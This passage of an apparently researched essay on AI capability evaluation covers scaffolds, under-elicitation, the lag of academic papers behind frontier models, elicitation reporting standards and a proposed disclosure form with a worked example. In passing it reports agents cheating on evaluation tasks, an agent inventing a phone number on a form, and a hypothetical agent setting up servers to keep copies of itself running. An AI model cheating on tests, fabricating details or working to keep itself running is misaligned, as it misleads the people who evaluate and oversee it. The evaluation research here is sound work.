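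He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but reports that the results went the other way. That is true of Opus on the harder questions once the faulty attempts are removed. In the main analysis, however, Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap at both levels. So it is still unclear whether stronger models need less help, though Opus's gap of 14 points or more shows that they can still need more than a little.

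Some of the effect may come from the tools, since ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. This difference might explain why Starace found larger effects than METR, whose scaffolds all suited the same kind of command-line work. The models also ran with their reasoning switched off to save money, so the results are a weak guide to what a determined user could achieve. Older models could gain even more from preparation. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

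### Scaffolds and safe behaviour

A scaffold can also change how safely a model appears to behave. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. The study followed a plan registered in advance and scored 60,112 answers.

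Two of the scaffolds, ReAct and one with several cooperating agents, each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, divides a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

Gringras traced much of this to how map-reduce split up multiple-choice questions. It usually dropped the answer options, so the copies answered a different kind of question from the one in the benchmark. In a further experiment, switching the same items between multiple-choice and open-ended form changed most scores by about 5 to 20 points. The open-ended answers needed a different scoring method, with a language model as judge, so the change is weak evidence of how safe the models were.

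The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Meta's Llama 4's by 18.8. A company that tested Opus 4.6 only with direct questions would have missed this drop. Gringras concludes that testers need to check each combination of model and scaffold separately. The case for this is good, although the benchmarks measure fairly mild faults and can't show how scaffolds affect catastrophic misuse. Opus 4.6 also helped build the study's software, and Gringras asks other teams to repeat the study with a different model.

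### Academic papers that test yesterday's models

Professional safety testers at least know about under-elicitation. Much of the academic literature pays it little attention, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). They found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. For 12,668 of them, they could compare the models tested with the best one available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

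The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later.

The 10.45-point gap is probably too high, because most papers don't include a test date and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that included a date and covered a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, so the typical gap could well lie between the two figures. Even a gap of 3.52 points means the models in the median paper were clearly weaker than the best available.

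The gap concerns which model researchers chose, and their settings can lower the results further. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models, and 2.2% of abstracts, stated whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such losses could compound. If nine choices each preserve 90% of a model's performance, together they preserve 0.9⁹, or 39%. They acknowledge that the choices interact and that one can make up for another, so the 39% figure is only an illustration.

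These limits matter more because about 52.5% of abstracts presented their findings as being about "AI" or language models in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis can't tell that the researchers tested a small, cheap model with its reasoning off. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many of the negative findings would disappear with a better model. They point to the UK AI Security Institute, which published a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025, as an organisation that treats each result as a measurement at one point in time of something that keeps changing.

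### Two kinds of claim and two kinds of error

Too much and too little adaptation cause different errors depending on the claim.

| | Too little adaptation | Too much adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling claim** | Testers miss an ability that a determined user could bring out. | Testers do part of the task themselves, or give hints that no real user would have. |
| **Unaided claim** | A faulty or needlessly bare set-up hides what the system does by itself. | The system gets credit for what its builders knew about the test tasks. |

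Reporting "AI can't do this" after testing a weak model without reasoning is the top-left error. The TaskRabbit run came close to the top-right error, because the researcher supplied a step that the model had got wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's first ARC-AGI-3 score belongs in the bottom left, because the test program kept deleting the model's reasoning. The office agent's forty-one tasks belong in the bottom right.

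For a decision about whether to release a model, the top left is usually the most dangerous. A company that underestimates a model's abilities may release something that helps a criminal. Overestimating them makes the company pay for safeguards it didn't need, and does more harm if repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

The amount of preparation also affects how much a result can prove. If a model completes a dangerous task after ten minutes of preparation, that is enough to show the ability exists, but testers learn very little from a failure after the same preparation. This is reversed for claims that a system works unaided, because a failure is more convincing when the system had help, as the research agents did in their shadow evaluations.

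METR's horizons fit best in the top row, as estimates of what models can do with a moderate amount of general preparation. A long horizon is fairly good evidence that a model can do difficult software work, if the cheating runs count as failures. A short horizon is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, particularly if people are willing to spend more time preparing it than METR's two to three engineer-weeks.

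## What an evaluation of autonomy should report

Readers can't tell whether testers prepared a model too much or too little unless the report describes the preparation. Several groups have published standards for such reports since 2025. The groups had different kinds of test in mind, so each standard covers some forms of human adaptation better than others.

### What the existing standards require

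Vaccaro's preregistration template requires the most detail about a prompt's history. Preregistration is a public, dated commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis before researchers collect the data. Under her template, researchers record the exact model version, the access date, the full text of every prompt, and the limits on tokens and retries. They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompt versions they tried, which models they used, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. If they plan to check a finding across several models or prompts, they must list all of them beforehand and report every one afterwards.

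Researchers may still change the setup partway through if they state the rule for changing it in advance. For instance, they could commit to adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and to using harder questions if it is above 90%. The office agent's builders could not have planned their line about dates this way, but they could have registered the finished prompt before running it on new tasks.

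*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In these tests a false negative is usually worse than a false positive, which is the main danger in the behavioural experiments Vaccaro wrote for. For each test, the developer must at least list its methods of prompting and sampling, the tools and scaffolding it gave the model, and any fine-tuning. For full credit, it must also explain how it designed the prompts and give the limits on time and tokens. Other items cover the number of runs, results under alternative conditions, and what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

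In their sample report, a fictional model's score rises from 47.3% with standard elicitation to 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and to 63.7% with extra scaffolding, higher resource limits and the best of five attempts. However, a developer can earn full credit without disclosing how many prompts it tried. The fictional developer also refines its methods on a subset of the test questions, and it is unclear from the sample text whether the final score excludes them. That may be acceptable for a claim about the most the model can do, but it would undermine a claim about what the model can do unaided.

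*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives benchmark builders the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether the tasks measure the intended ability, whether the scoring detects real success, and how the builders report results. Under the reporting items, builders should keep a private test set, give statistical significance, and compare agents with people and with trivial programs. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed scoring, and none met every reporting item. On the airline part of one benchmark, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o, because many tasks were deliberately impossible. The checklist has no item on the prompts or scaffolds that people tried, understandably, since benchmark builders can't know what later users will do.

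In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) consider single long real-world tasks, where people may step in when an agent gets stuck. They recommend that evaluators state what they are measuring, record when, why and how people intervened, publish the logs, monitor the agent as it works, do dry runs first, and report the cost. They found that almost every published evaluation of this kind lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs or an account of costs.

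Kapoor and colleagues tried this themselves by asking Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were necessary because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form. The researchers acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure rather than the agent was a judgement call. Before the main run, they had also fixed faults exposed by two dry runs, which is human adaptation to the same task. This is fine for their purpose of finding out the most an agent could do.

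The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most legal weight. It is voluntary, but EU regulators presume that companies following it comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report before it releases one of the most advanced models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, and what conditions would invalidate that justification. An appendix also requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what likely misusers could manage.

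These duties mainly guard against too little preparation. A company could fulfil them by spending months working on prompts and still tell the public that the model did everything by itself.

### How much companies disclose

The available audits of how companies report elicitation cover models from 2025, so practice may have improved since. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, and they came out before the standard did. Of 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or partly by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included a full description of elicitation. Gemini's report met at most five of 19 applicable criteria for any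 one test.

An apparently minor choice of test format can hide progress. When OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions with one correct option each, it scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's designers later used their recommended version, in which a model has to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

All three auditors had helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying. But two of them independently assessed most of the tests, and they invited the companies to dispute the results.

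The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reports with the Code's requirement on elicitation. It lists methods for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and marks Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud "Not Mentioned". OpenAI reported using custom training, scaffolding and prompting, but did not specify in which tests. Anthropic disclosed that, like the office agent's builders, it had revised prompts after analysing failures.

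It is unclear whether disclosure is improving. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found the quality of reporting had declined. Both could be right, because *Frontier AI Auditing* is mainly about how companies report external audits.

### Whether preregistration changed psychology

Psychologists have had longer to find out whether stricter reporting changes results. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, and two of the three comparisons she cites support this. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found that the median effect was a correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the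 results. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of these, compared with 96% of ordinary papers.

The third comparison had a different result. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects.

None of these comparisons was a randomised experiment, and researchers who choose to preregister may also choose riskier hypotheses. Still, the pattern suggests that a written plan does little by itself, since researchers can keep it vague or depart from it. A commitment to publish whatever the results probably does more. This is a reason to give a final run on unseen tasks and the publication of every attempt more weight in AI evaluations than a written plan.

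### A combined standard

The table below combines these standards with practices from earlier cases. A developer would complete it for any claim about autonomy or a dangerous ability.

| Field | What the developer reports | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Ceiling or unaided, and for what kind of task | Kapoor and colleagues on stating what a test measures |
| Access to tasks | Who saw which tasks, and when | Chollet's developer-aware generalization; Perez and colleagues' count of examples |
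| Versions tried | Number of prompts, scaffolds, seeds and model versions | Vaccaro's pilot history; Singh and colleagues on private versions |
| Choice of run | The rule for choosing the reported score | Agarwal and colleagues on scores that involve a maximum |
| Elicitation effort | Working time, money, and how the score rose with them | McCaslin and colleagues; Kapoor and colleagues on cost |
| Freeze date | When people stopped changing the scaffold | Vaccaro's dated registration |
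| Held-out run | Results on tasks the builders had not seen | METR's separate test set; Zhu and colleagues on private tests |
| Minimal scaffold | Results with basic tools and a short prompt, and for a program that does nothing | ARC Prize's two labelled conditions; Kang and colleagues' ladder; Zhu and colleagues |
| Interventions | When, why and how people helped during a run | Kapoor and colleagues; Google DeepMind's interaction cards |
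| All attempts | Every run, including failures and abandoned ones | Vaccaro on full reporting; AGMAI's request for failures |

The type of claim determines which fields matter most. To judge a ceiling claim, a reader mainly needs to know the elicitation effort. Readers can't put much weight on an unaided claim without the held-out run, the freeze date and the record of who saw the tasks.

Someone outside the development team should write the held-out tasks and withhold them from the team until the final run. On the freeze date, the team can publish a digital fingerprint of its prompts and code, a short string calculated from the files. Any later change to the files would change the string, so an auditor could confirm that the team tested the frozen version. The team should also decide before the final run which kinds of help count as avoidable, because if the agent crashes after nearly succeeding,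 the team will be tempted to blame the infrastructure.

### A worked example

Suppose a company tests whether its agent can set up and repair rented servers, which a model would have to do to keep copies of itself running. It announces that the agent "completes 85% of server tasks autonomously". The company then fills in the form.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | Unaided, for setting up and repairing rented servers |
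| Access to tasks | Three engineers read the 40 development tasks from July 13. A contractor wrote 60 held-out tasks, which the engineers did not see before the final run. |
| Versions tried | 46 prompts, 5 scaffolds, 2 model versions; 6 seeds for the final version |
| Choice of run | The announcement used the best of six development runs. The form uses the average. |
| Elicitation effort | 27 engineer-weeks and $18,500 in model fees. The average number of development tasks completed was 15 at the start, 30 after six weeks and 31 after nine. |
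| Freeze date | September 14 |
| Held-out run | September 21 to 23, with three attempts at each task: 108 successes in 180 attempts |
| Minimal scaffold | An average of 15 of the 40 development tasks, and 63 successes in 180 held-out attempts. A program that does nothing completes no tasks. |
| Interventions | Operators helped in 18 of the 108 successes. In six, they only completed identity checks that require a person. In 12, they pointed out a mistake. |
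| All attempts | Logs of about 2,300 development attempts and 360 held-out attempts |

The announced 85% comes from the best of six runs, which completed 34 of the 40 development tasks. The average run completed 31, or 77.5%. On the held-out tasks, the agent succeeded in 108 of 180 attempts, or 60%. Counting the 12 successes with avoidable help as failures leaves 96, or 53%. The score for unaided success is therefore about 32 points lower than the announced one, and more than half of that difference comes from using new tasks.

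The new tasks might simply have been harder, but the minimal scaffold provides a check. It scored 37.5% on the development tasks and 35% on the held-out tasks, so the two sets were probably about equally difficult. The engineers' work added 40 points on the tasks they had studied and about 18 on the tasks they had not. The share of the improvement that carried over is

(53.3 − 35.0) / (77.5 − 37.5) = 0.46,

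or a little less than half.

Sixty tasks are still a small sample. If n is the number of tasks, k the number of attempts at each, p the success rate, and ρ the correlation between attempts at the same task, the standard error is

√[p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (nk)].

The standard error here is 3.7 percentage points if attempts at the same task are independent, and 6.4 if they always have the same result. The 95% margin is therefore about 7 to 13 points either way. Even with the wider margin, the upper limit is 66%, far below the announced figure.

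The 53% figure would be the wrong one for deciding whether to release the model, because a criminal could help the agent and let it try again. Suppose the agent completes 49 of the 60 held-out tasks, or 82%, at least once when it can receive help and has three attempts at each task. This is a better estimate of the most the agent can do. It is close to the original 85%, but the two figures measure quite different things. The 82% may still be too low. The development score had almost stopped rising by the ninth week, so more prompt work of the same kind would probably have added little, but further training might have added more.

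A company that wanted the agent to look safe could have announced only the 35% result from the minimal scaffold. With the completed form, the company could instead report that the agent completed 53% of unfamiliar server tasks without avoidable help, and 82% at least once in three attempts with help.

### Objections

Developers may complain about the cost, although most of the fields only record what they already know. In the example, the 360 held-out attempts would cost about $2,900 at the same price per attempt as the development runs. Writing the 60 tasks would cost more, since at four hours each they would take six working weeks. If the company's engineers then read the failures, it could not use those tasks as held-out tasks again. This is a reasonable expense before the release of a leading model, but it may be too much for a small academic team.

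Such a team could start with the three core items that Gringras and Salahshoor propose for academic papers: the exact model version, how the tested model compares with the best available, and whether its reasoning was on. They estimate that this would add about two sentences to a typical paper, and they want journals to reject papers that omit these items before review. Some long tasks are also too expensive to repeat. The iPhone app cost about $1,000 for one run, nearly all of it spent on checking whether Apple had replied. For such tasks, evaluators can write "none" in the held-out field and claim only that the agent succeeded once.

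Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping their scaffolds secret. But a company can report that it tried 46 prompts while revealing almost nothing about their contents, and it can publish a fingerprint to prove when it froze them without revealing the text. If the details are needed to judge the result, the company can show them to an auditor. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this for sensitive information, along with a published statement from the third party that examined it.

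Confidential audits have a weakness, because the company may control what the auditor can publish, as OpenAI did with METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. The EU Code partly addresses this for the independent evaluators to whom companies must give access after a release. If these evaluators follow the Code's conditions, companies normally can't delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The issue has also come up in the United States. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a bill introduced there in July 2026 with independent evaluation in its title, and an October Reuters report about a fight over what such reviews make public. At a minimum, auditors should be free to publish the numbers in the form, even when the prompts stay secret.

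Some details could help criminals, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards or a question about altering a pathogen. Developers can redact these and still publish how many prompts they tried. Occasionally a number might also be hazardous. For example, criminals could learn from a large gap between results with the minimal and full scaffolds on a weapons test that more preparation improves results. In that case, it makes sense to give the figure only to the auditor and state publicly that the field is confidential.

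A harder problem is that a company could complete every field and still mislead people by exploring privately, keeping the version that worked, and registering it as though it were the first. Vaccaro acknowledges this danger and answers that a dishonest researcher would have to lie explicitly in the pilot history, and that others may be able to expose the lie. An auditor could compare the form with the company's computing bills. About 2,300 development attempts at $8 each should cost around $18,500, so a bill for $60,000 would suggest that thousands of attempts were missing from the form.

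Filling in the form honestly doesn't make a bad test valid. The airline benchmark rewards an agent for doing nothing, so its scores would be meaningless however carefully a developer recorded the prompts. Comparing the agent with a do-nothing program would expose that fault, but finding other faults requires an expert to read the tasks and logs.

Finally, strict plans could discourage researchers from following up surprises. Kapoor and colleagues found the invented phone number by reading the logs. They also noticed that the agent, without being asked, had started giving routine checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Researchers should be able to publish such findings at once, labelled as exploratory, without a freeze date or a held-out run. Vaccaro argues that a surprise is also more credible if researchers first report it as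 one and then confirm it in a registered study. To claim that agents generally cut their own costs without help, researchers can freeze the set-up and test it on new tasks.
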